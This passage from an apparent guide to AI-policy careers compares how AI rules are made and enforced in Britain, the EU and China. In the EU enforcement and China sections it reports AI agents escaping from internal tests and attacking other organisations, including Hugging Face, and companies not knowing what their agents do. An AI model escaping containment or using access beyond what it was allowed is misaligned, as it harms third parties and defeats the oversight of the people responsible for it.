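García Martínez leads this work for ControlAI, so she is reporting on her own campaign. A comparison co-written by lgonza, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, is only slightly more independent. According to its disclosure, some ControlAI staff founded the writers' group, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The comparison puts the campaign's supporters at 125 in May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, and reports that about half of the previously uncommitted politicians it met had signed. Roughly three staff did the briefings. It is fairly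 easy to check the number of public supporters, but not how the campaign affected what those politicians did afterward.

About half of the 93 sat in the House of Lords, so the group included only about 7 per cent of MPs. The comparison's other cases also show that signatures are only loosely related to laws. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, gathered 412 MPs' signatures for a climate law, and the government announced a bill 18 months after the campaign began. Zero Hour, a smaller climate campaign, had 246 supporters after five and a half years and still had no law. Friends of the Earth had far more staff and about 200,000 people writing to MPs, but the most important difference was that the government adopted its proposal.

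ControlAI has had much less contact with ministers. A study co-written by lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as the study acknowledges. Still, companies were talking to the ministers who could introduce a bill, whereas ControlAI's campaign has mainly persuaded people who can ask for one.

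### British posts compared

| Post | Entry | Nationality | Tenure | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Open competition on merit | British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and some Europeans with settled status; some security posts are for British nationals only | Permanent, across governments | Drafts options, bills and guidance for a minister to approve |
| Special adviser | A minister's personal choice, with the prime minister's approval | As for civil servants | Ends when the minister leaves | Advises on politics and policy, but cannot manage civil servants or authorise spending |
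| AISI technical employee | Competition based on research or engineering skill | As for civil servants, plus security vetting that usually requires some years of UK residence | Often fixed-term | Designs tests and interprets results, but cannot stop a release |
| Parliamentary researcher | Hired by one MP or peer | Right to work in the UK, plus vetting for a pass | Depends on the employer keeping their seat and wanting their help | Drafts questions, speeches and amendments |
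| MP | Election, usually after selection by a party | British, Irish and eligible Commonwealth citizens | Until the next election, at most five years away | Votes, questions ministers and proposes amendments, under pressure from whips |

There is little published evidence on how much these posts matter, and no British study seems to match the research that followed congressional aides from office to office. That research suggested that good staff make the most difference when their employer already has power. In Britain, this would favour civil servants and special advisers who work for the AI minister or the prime minister over researchers who work for a backbencher. A special adviser probably has the most influence per month, but can lose the job overnight in a reshuffle. Three politicians have led on AI since 2024, and the officials who stayed through those changes know why earlier drafts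 of the bill stalled.

Reorganisations weaken that advantage because, Hogarth warns, they make civil servants leave. Ministers find it harder to replace AISI's specialists with generalists, and the November letter suggests that the specialists can now reach the prime minister directly. Someone who wants to write binding rules would still do better in a policy team, because AISI's testers cannot introduce or enforce them.

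A job as a researcher in a parliamentarian's office may be more useful than its low rank suggests. García Martínez found that parliamentarians' teams often have only two to five people, and some peers have no staff. Few of these offices have anyone with time to study AI, so one knowledgeable researcher could supply expertise that would otherwise come from a campaign or a company. She advises people who brief politicians to admit the limits of their expertise and to suggest a specific next step, after one parliamentarian complained that he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She also reports that colleagues with technical backgrounds do this work well. Her advice is based on long experience, but she has an interest in drawing people into advocacy.

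Narayan's career shows how quickly someone can move between these posts. He was a civil servant before he entered Parliament in July 2024, became a junior minister under Starmer, and was attending cabinet two years after his election. Most new MPs never become ministers, and civil servants must resign before they can stand for Parliament, so a civil servant who followed his path would give up a secure post for a small chance of a much more powerful one.

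## The European Union and its member states

The European Union's AI Act places binding safety duties on companies that develop the most powerful models, the kind of law that British ministers promised but never introduced. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect those models and fine the companies. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, so the Commission's influence depends on how much they want to sell in Europe.

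### How EU laws are made

Normally only the Commission can propose an EU law. Officials in one of its departments write a draft, and other departments comment on it. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, then approve it together.

The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council. In Parliament, a committee picks one of its members as rapporteur to lead the work, and the other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. In the Council, diplomats and ministry specialists from each government go through the text line by line. The country holding the rotating six-month presidency chairs these meetings and drafts the compromises. Council approval usually requires the support of at least 15 governments that represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments that represent more than 35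 per cent.

Small teams from the Commission, Parliament and Council then settle the text in private meetings called trilogues. They work from a document that sets out each institution's version in its own column, with the draft agreement in a fourth. For the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, this document was the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which ran to 228 pages. Interest groups can still get the papers. The Bavarian business association vbw, for example, has put online a copy dated the day after the negotiators reached their deal.

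Parliament and the Council rarely change a text after the trilogues. Parliament voted for its own version of the 2026 amendments in March, then replaced it in June with one identical to the final law (European Parliament, 2026). Anyone who wants to change an EU law therefore has to persuade the Commission before it publishes the proposal, or persuade a rapporteur or government before the trilogues end.

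### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for purposes such as recruitment and medical devices, so a model that can do thousands of things did not clearly fit. Governments in the Council began adding clauses on general-purpose AI later that year. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament voted to require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, to assess and reduce the models' risks. Parliament's two rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

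Spain held the Council presidency that autumn and proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. The trilogues were making progress on this basis until November, when Germany, France and Italy turned against the proposal under pressure from their own AI companies, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Those companies included Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that companies could choose whether to sign a code, but would be bound by it if they did. Euractiv (2023), which saw the governments' paper, reported that there would be no penalties at first.

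The three countries have about 47 per cent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The negotiators reached agreement on December 8, after three days of talks.

The final Act imposes two tiers of binding duties. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. France, Germany and Italy therefore lost the main argument. The code survived, but as a way for companies to show they are obeying the law.

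Assistants did much of the detailed bargaining. Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, and Laura Caroli, who worked for Benifei, led the technical negotiations for the two rapporteurs. Those meetings were private, so it is hard to tell which wording came from the assistants and which the rapporteurs would have insisted on anyway.

### Staff in the European Parliament

The European Parliament employed 5,351 permanent officials, 1,282 political group staff and 3,287 assistants to individual members (MEPs) in 2020, according to *From Advisor to Interparliamentary Networker* (Högenauer and Neuhold, 2026). Its review of earlier research finds that MEPs delegate most to permanent officials on matters of little political importance, such as the detailed measures that fill in a law after its adoption. Officials can even steer that work, but on other matters MEPs can reduce them to "paper keepers".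 Political group staff spend much of their time putting together compromises.

This suggests that permanent officials will have more room to shape later adjustments to the AI Act than they had to shape its contested parts. For example, the Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Few MEPs are likely to study such a measure closely.

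Assistants also carry information between offices. Ringe, Victor and Gross (2012), in *Keeping Your Friends Close and Your Enemies Closer*, asked MEPs' staff which other offices they were in contact with. One person answered for each office that replied, generally the staffer responsible for environmental policy. The researchers then compared these contacts with how often each pair of MEPs voted the same way. They had tried to collect the same data in the US Congress, but nobody there would disclose it.

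"Keeping Your Friends Close and Your Enemies Closer?" argues that legislators become more confident in their own positions by talking to both allies and opponents. Because a legislator knows which way each source leans, an ally's information is more useful the more the two agree, and an opponent's is more useful the more they disagree. If that is right, an assistant who talks to rival offices may mainly reinforce what their MEP already thinks. Fong's study of Congress suggests otherwise, since well-informed members there moved colleagues from the other party closer to their own positions.

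The European evidence is fragile. Ringe, Victor and Gross report that their results changed when they measured the connections between offices differently, which didn't surprise them given the small sample. The interviews also date from 2007 and concern environmental policy. The study gives good reason to take assistants' networks seriously, but it cannot show how many votes on an AI law those networks would change.

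### From drafting to enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Commission says that in the meantime its AI Office, which supervises these models, collected information from the companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The main questions are now about how to apply the Act. Officials have to judge whether a company tested a model well enough, whether its safeguards are adequate and whether an incident was serious. Someone who wants to influence those judgements needs to reach the AI Office, rather than a rapporteur or a government as in 2023.

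The Commission can increase the pressure on a company in steps:

1. It demands documents and answers. It can fine a company just for refusing, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.
2. If the answers are insufficient, its staff or outside experts evaluate the model themselves.
3. It requires the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
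4. It fines the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The British and American testing institutes have nothing like this. The maximum fine is also much larger than California's $1 million.

The AI Office is still building the capacity to use its powers. When enforcement began, it was adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. In September the Commission was still working on secure environments for testing advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least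 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AISI already had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

### The Code of Practice and the scientific panel

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. They published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

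The drafters had unusual influence for people outside government. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and a few other researchers led the work on the safety chapter, which turned the Act's short list of duties into specific commitments. For example, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. That deadline is longer than those in Illinois and New York but shorter than California's usual one. The drafters' influence was limited, because a code that the leading companies rejected would have been of little use to the Commission.

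A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. The Act lets the panel issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. An alert allows but does not require the Commission to start using its powers. The panel is new and held its first in-person meeting on November 23, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës the vice-chair.

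The panel already seems to have some informal influence. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the AI Office followed the panel's advice in sending requests about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring. A formal alert would be harder to ignore because the Commission would have to explain why it had not acted on experts' evidence of a concrete danger.

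### The first information requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. On September 1 it confirmed that they had gone to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). That number is a poor measure of safety enforcement because, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), these companies had not published summaries of their training data, and a separate set of requests covered safety.

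In early November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a reporting duty cannot reveal every incident, however large the fine, and the Commission will need to look at how companies monitor their agents.

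OpenAI and Anthropic both replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

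The companies may argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so some lawyers think it does not apply to models still being tested. A Commission official told journalists that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

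The second argument, that the duty to assess risks also covers development, seems more useful for safety. If the courts accept it, the AI Office could ask about a company's precautions before a model escapes. Under the first argument, officials could act only after a model had escaped and caused trouble in Europe. If the courts reject both, the Act will not cover incidents like the summer's worst, and only a new law could change that.

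### How the Omnibus reopened the law

The EU amended the Act when it was barely two years old. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

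The official reason for the postponement, given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Private European bodies, whose committees consist largely of industry experts, write the standards. Their slow work helped to postpone a law that Parliament and the Council had already passed.

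The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025. Negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026, Parliament voted on June 16 and the Council on June 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The original Act had taken more than three years. The EU separated these amendments from a wider package and rushed them through so that they would apply before August 2, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They entered into force on July 27.

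The Omnibus shows that EU laws, which are supposed to be hard to undo, are easier to undo when the Commission wants the change and a deadline is close. Anyone who blocked the deal would have been responsible for imposing duties before the standards and many national authorities were ready.

Not all the changes favoured industry. The Omnibus banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. It also kept the duties on frontier models and the Commission's power to enforce them. But in November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

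### What the Commission and national authorities control

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | AI Office |
| AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| AI built into very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Most other AI systems, such as recruitment software | National authorities |
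| AI used by EU institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Military and national-security uses of AI | National governments, outside the Act |

This gives the Commission nearly all regulatory power over frontier AI. An official at a national authority might deal with a hospital that uses a model badly but cannot order the developer to withdraw the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warns that enforcement also depends on governments giving their authorities enough resources. A government that dislikes the Act can therefore weaken it at home by withholding those resources, without having to vote against it.

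National governments influence frontier policy mainly through the Council, and through control of their own armed forces, intelligence agencies and research budgets.

### Influence outside Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through companies' own choices, much as California's car-emission rules spread to other states. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A risk assessment prepared for the AI Office usually covers the same model that Americans and Indians use. Most of the relevant companies have signed the code.

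However, a company can choose not to release a model in the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. It is also hard to show that the Act, like California's law, changed what companies do, since the leading developers already had safety frameworks. The incidents of summer 2026 happened after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code, so signing didn't guarantee adequate precautions.

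A more serious objection is that Europe hosts few frontier developers. The Commission can keep a model out of the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training one in Texas or using it internally. Keeping a model out would also hurt European businesses, many of which rely on American software. The threat of exclusion is credible against a single dangerous release, because customers can use another model for a while, but much less credible against all of a company's models.

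US pressure adds to the problem. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission still fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under its digital competition law. But the US government can also withhold AI models that the EU needs. In June it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and later in the year it temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from frontier models. If it did so again, the Commission could have a legal right to evaluate a model that its developer was forbidden to show it.

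EU rules therefore seem most likely to spread when compliance is cheap and a company can do it once for all its markets, as with safety frameworks and incident reports. They are least likely to make a company delay a model that it and its government consider vital to the race with China.

### European posts compared

| Post | Entry | Nationality | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission official | Open competition, then selection by a department; usually permanent | EU citizens | Drafts laws, requests and decisions for superiors and commissioners to approve |
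| Contract agent | Selection test and interview; many specialist contracts last at most six years | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Often technical, such as designing tests or judging a company's evidence |
| Seconded national expert | Nomination by a public employer at home, which keeps paying the salary; normally up to four years | Mostly EU citizens | Advises and drafts under an official's supervision |
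| Parliamentary assistant | An MEP's personal choice; ends with the MEP's term at the latest | EU citizens, with rare exceptions | Drafts amendments and negotiates, as far as the MEP allows |
| National diplomat in Brussels | National foreign service or a ministry | Citizens of that country | Negotiates in the Council on instructions from the capital |

The best post depends on the stage a law has reached. When Parliament was amending the AI Act, an assistant to a rapporteur could negotiate its text, while most of the roughly 2,000 accredited assistants had nothing to do with it. China Observers' *Invisible but Influential* (2025), which studied assistants' work on China policy, stresses that MEPs hire their assistants directly. An applicant therefore needs to know or impress the right MEP rather than pass a competition. Applicants also can't easily plan to work for a rapporteur, because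 committees choose rapporteurs only after the Commission proposes a law.

Now that the Commission is enforcing the Act, a technical specialist in the AI Office probably has more influence over frontier developers. The office is small, and few of its lawyers and generalists could tell whether a company's evaluation was sound. Commissioners and senior officials still decide whether to open proceedings against an American company, and they will weigh trade and diplomacy as well as the evidence. A specialist on a six-year contract may also have to leave soon after learning the work.

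Diplomats have little freedom to depart from their governments' instructions, but their governments' votes matter. An official in Paris or Berlin who drafts those instructions may have more influence than the diplomat who delivers them. The official may also have much more influence than a counterpart in a small country, unless that country holds the Council presidency. Experts seconded to the Commission bring knowledge of their own administrations and return with an understanding of how the Commission works. They can face divided loyalties if their government opposes a measure they are helping to write.

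People can move between these careers. Högenauer and Neuhold describe how political group staff who have served at least two terms can enter Parliament's permanent administration through special competitions. They also note research that found growing political pressure on senior appointments there, so party connections may help even in posts meant to be neutral.

British and American citizens cannot normally take the staff jobs unless they also hold an EU nationality. Their best chance of shaping EU policy is as outside experts. Bengio helped write the safety chapter and now sits on the scientific panel without a career in Brussels, though few people have his reputation.

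## China

China's first binding regulation on AI took effect in March 2022, more than four years before the European Commission could enforce its rules on powerful models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, drafted it alone, three other agencies signed the final version, and no legislature voted on it. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) counts it and a second regulation, on AI-generated media, among the world's first detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI. Both regulations deal mainly with what people see online, so they are better evidence of how China makes AI rules than of how it handles catastrophic risk.

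### Who sets the direction and who writes the text

Communist Party leaders set policy priorities, and officials several levels below them decide most of the content of the rules. In April 2025 the Politburo, a group of roughly two dozen senior Party leaders, held a study session on AI at which President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor risks, give early warnings and respond to emergencies. His remarks imposed no requirements on developers, but ministry officials learned from them that proposals on the subject would be welcome.

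Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events create a problem, and officials interpret it through Xi's views and Party ideology. Academics, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and finally Party and government offices write the rule. Ideas often move in both directions between these layers. In early 2024 Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was helping to write particular AI regulations, although Xi could overrule those who wrote them.

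| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Politburo | Sets general priorities and can settle disputes between ministries |
| State Council | Acts as China's cabinet, issues national AI plans and directs the ministries |
| CAC | Belongs to both Party and government, and leads on AI services offered to the public |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry and oversees an influential technical think tank |
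| Ministry of Science and Technology | Manages research policy and ethics |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and large investments, including computing infrastructure |
| TC260 | Writes national cybersecurity standards, including tests for AI models |

The CAC can also punish a company before any specific rule exists. In December 2017 its Beijing branch summoned managers of Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories to suit each reader, and criticised them for vulgar content and for operating without a permit. The following April the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the app's founder apologised publicly. The regulation on recommendation algorithms came more than three years later. Officials acted without a published standard, as they did in the US when they ordered two Anthropic models offline.

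### From a face-swapping video to a regulation

In February 2019 an internet user posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. It spread quickly and started an argument about copyright and consent, and he removed it within two days. That April a subcommittee of the national legislature announced changes to the draft civil code that would ban people from faking someone's likeness with information technology. The subcommittee said "some ministries" had raised the problem.

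The CAC still knew little about the technology. Early in 2019 it had asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and government bodies, to form a committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee with two academic partners. Its members asked companies for policy suggestions and examples of software that made or detected deepfakes, and began writing tests for the detection tools.

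In August a new face-swapping app, Zao, caused another outcry. Three months later the CAC and two other agencies banned the use of deep learning to create fake news and required labels on falsified video and audio. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hasty response to Zao. Chinese regulators often issue a quick rule, see what works and then write a better one.

In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued a document calling for measures on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, it was the first Party policy document to ask for them specifically. Officials and their advisers had already been working on both subjects for more than a year, so much of the work came before the formal instruction.

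Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, influenced the wording of regulation by promoting "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for the term "deepfakes". Regulators adopted it. The CAC published a draft in January 2022 and a final regulation, signed with the industry and public security ministries, that November. Although its name was more neutral, the regulation was much broader than a rule on fake videos. It covered AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and required labels, checks on users' prompts and entries in a government registry of algorithms.

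OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The CAC decided that the new regulation was not enough and proposed another in April 2023. The draft would have required training data and chatbots' answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version was much less restrictive.

People with no official post sometimes get their ideas into Chinese regulations. In 2020 a magazine article, based on work by labour sociologists, described how algorithms pushed food-delivery workers into dangerous schedules. Within a year the CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for such workers. But Sheehan starts with finished regulations and traces their terms backwards, so his studies miss the ideas that officials rejected and cannot show how often outsiders succeed.

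### The rules on human-like AI

The CAC used a similar but much faster process to make rules on AI services that imitate human personalities. It published a draft on December 27, 2025 and took comments until January 25, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft responded to fears that people could become addicted to AI companions, and it started a heated debate in China's AI community. The CAC and four other agencies published the final rules on April 10, and they took effect on July 15, 2026.

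The final text therefore came less than four months after the draft. The deepfake regulation had taken ten months, and a US agency often needs more than a year. The CAC could also reuse tools and working relationships from its earlier rules, neither of which it had in 2019.

As with generative AI, the final rules were narrower than the draft. They apply to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, writes that they exclude customer-service bots and productivity tools. It is unclear whose comments persuaded the CAC, but in both cases the months after the draft appeared were a good time to argue for changes.

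The CAC still leads the regulation of AI services used by the public. The planning commission and the industry ministry helped to issue the 2026 rules, but Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services* describes supervision centred on the CAC. In 2023 Sheehan suggested that the CAC might lose its lead as regulation moved beyond online content, while the science ministry could gain influence. His forecast may prove more accurate for research. In March 2026 several regulators ordered organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work now needs outside expert review, according to Latham & Watkins.

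China's 2023 generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public, and its draft rules on human-like AI also excluded systems that companies use only internally. This is a serious gap because developers can lose control of an AI system before they release it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If a Chinese developer had a similar accident, Chinese officials and lawyers would have to rely on general cybersecurity and computer crime laws.

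### TC260 and the tests that models must pass

TC260, a committee of officials, researchers and company engineers, supplies much of the detail that regulations may leave out, such as how to measure whether a chatbot is safe. In early 2024 it published security requirements for generative AI that list 31 kinds of risk. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of the questions drawn.

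These requirements are formally voluntary. But a company needs a security assessment before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion, and it risks being refused approval if it ignores the committee's tests. An engineer who helps write the tests can therefore affect every major Chinese chatbot without holding government office.

Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. TC260 covers more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The revised version discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it is not binding. If the committee added those dangers to the tests that developers take before a launch, the CAC could enforce testing for them without a new law. That would be stronger evidence of how seriously China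 takes catastrophic risk than another speech would be.

### The national legislature and the missing AI law

The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and normally meets once a year. Its Standing Committee passes most laws. Party leaders approve important bills in advance, and the full congress has never rejected one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not need the congress to approve each AI rule because existing statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, already give the agency authority.

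China had no general AI law at the end of 2025, though one had once seemed likely. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and two groups of legal scholars published their own versions. Sheehan expected a national law to build on the narrower regulations. But the State Council left the law out of its 2025 plan, and that October the Standing Committee instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and calls for ethical rules and better monitoring of risks.

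The government has not fully explained the change. Officials may have wanted to avoid burdening companies competing with American developers, or to keep rules they could revise quickly. Ministries may also have disagreed, since a general law would probably settle which of them was in charge. The delay matters less than it would in Europe because the CAC can already regulate AI services offered to the public. A law would still be the clearest way to cover what developers do with powerful models before release.

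### Safety institutes and laboratories

CAICT has more obvious influence than most Chinese institutes because it works with regulators before a rule exists and then offers companies tests and certificates. Shi Lin, a director there, led the committee that studied deepfakes. In September 2023 he began leading an industry alliance's new committee on AI safety and security. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through the alliance.

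The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a network whose members include CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has no power to regulate and no known testing staff comparable to that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The association gives foreign governments and scientists someone to contact, which is useful in a system with so many ministries. Its effect within China is much harder to see. Several of its leading figures advised the government before it existed, so officials' adoption of their ideas isn't always evidence of the association's influence.

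The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains models and studies their dangers. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a voluntary framework for managing frontier AI risks. It proposes limits on models' abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The 2025 edition of Concordia AI's report series *State of AI Safety in China* found that the number of Chinese research papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year. This is good evidence of growing interest among scientists, although Concordia has a stake in the field it describes. It does not show that ministers read the papers. The experts' language does appear in official documents, including TC260's framework, but there is no well-documented case in which their advice led regulators to delay a powerful model because it might cause a catastrophe.

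### The AI dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The current dialogue began in New York on September 20, 2026, when Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Caixin (2026) reported. The meeting was part of regular trade negotiations, and China's Commerce Ministry plans to continue the AI work through those negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both men have direct access to their presidents and already have a reason to keep meeting, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about safety.

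Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments announced that they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

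The channel will work only if each government first learns of incidents in its own country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to warn each other. His example was an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

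China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI developers to report incidents, and California normally gives them 15 days. The Chinese government could therefore tell American officials about an escaped AI agent before the company that built it does.

Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But a week later the governments had still not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

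Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's version goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it is one side's oral summary, and "major" could exclude many military actions. The Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) reported that Trump also said he and Xi would jointly introduce "certain safety measures", which he did not specify.

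The governments set the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Both countries have some experience to share. China requires assessments that focus on content, while American officials test for dangerous abilities but depend on companies to volunteer their models.

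### Careers in China and careers about China

| Role | Who can normally hold it | What it can influence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or CAC official | Chinese citizens, mostly through a national examination | The text of rules and how officials apply them | Party discipline, and limits on foreign travel and contacts |
| Researcher at a policy institute such as CAICT | Mostly Chinese citizens | Studies, tests and early proposals for ministries | Little freedom to criticise policy in public |
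| University or laboratory scientist | Chinese citizens and some foreigners | Safety research and expert advice | Suspicion of foreign links in either country |
| Company policy or standards specialist | Chinese citizens and some foreigners | Comments on drafts and technical standards | Pressure to put the employer's interests first |
| Analyst or dialogue organiser abroad | Mostly foreigners | What other governments understand about China | Loss of access to China, or trouble obtaining a security clearance at home |

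Chinese citizens have by far the best chance of changing a Chinese rule. CAC officials have formal authority over the text, but Sheehan's cases suggest that CAICT researchers may have more freedom to shape its substance, because the CAC asks for help before it has settled its own views. Scientists can advise the government while keeping their research careers. Party membership helps in getting many official posts and is required for some.

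Officials who handle state secrets must pass vetting and get permission to travel abroad, and restrictions can continue after they leave the job. Foreign residence rights or close foreign relatives may rule out such a post. Someone who wants to work with foreign safety researchers should consider these restrictions before taking such a job. Chinese experts outside government can discuss the dangers of AI quite openly, but a proposal that implies criticism of Party leaders or of censorship could end their influence or lead to punishment.

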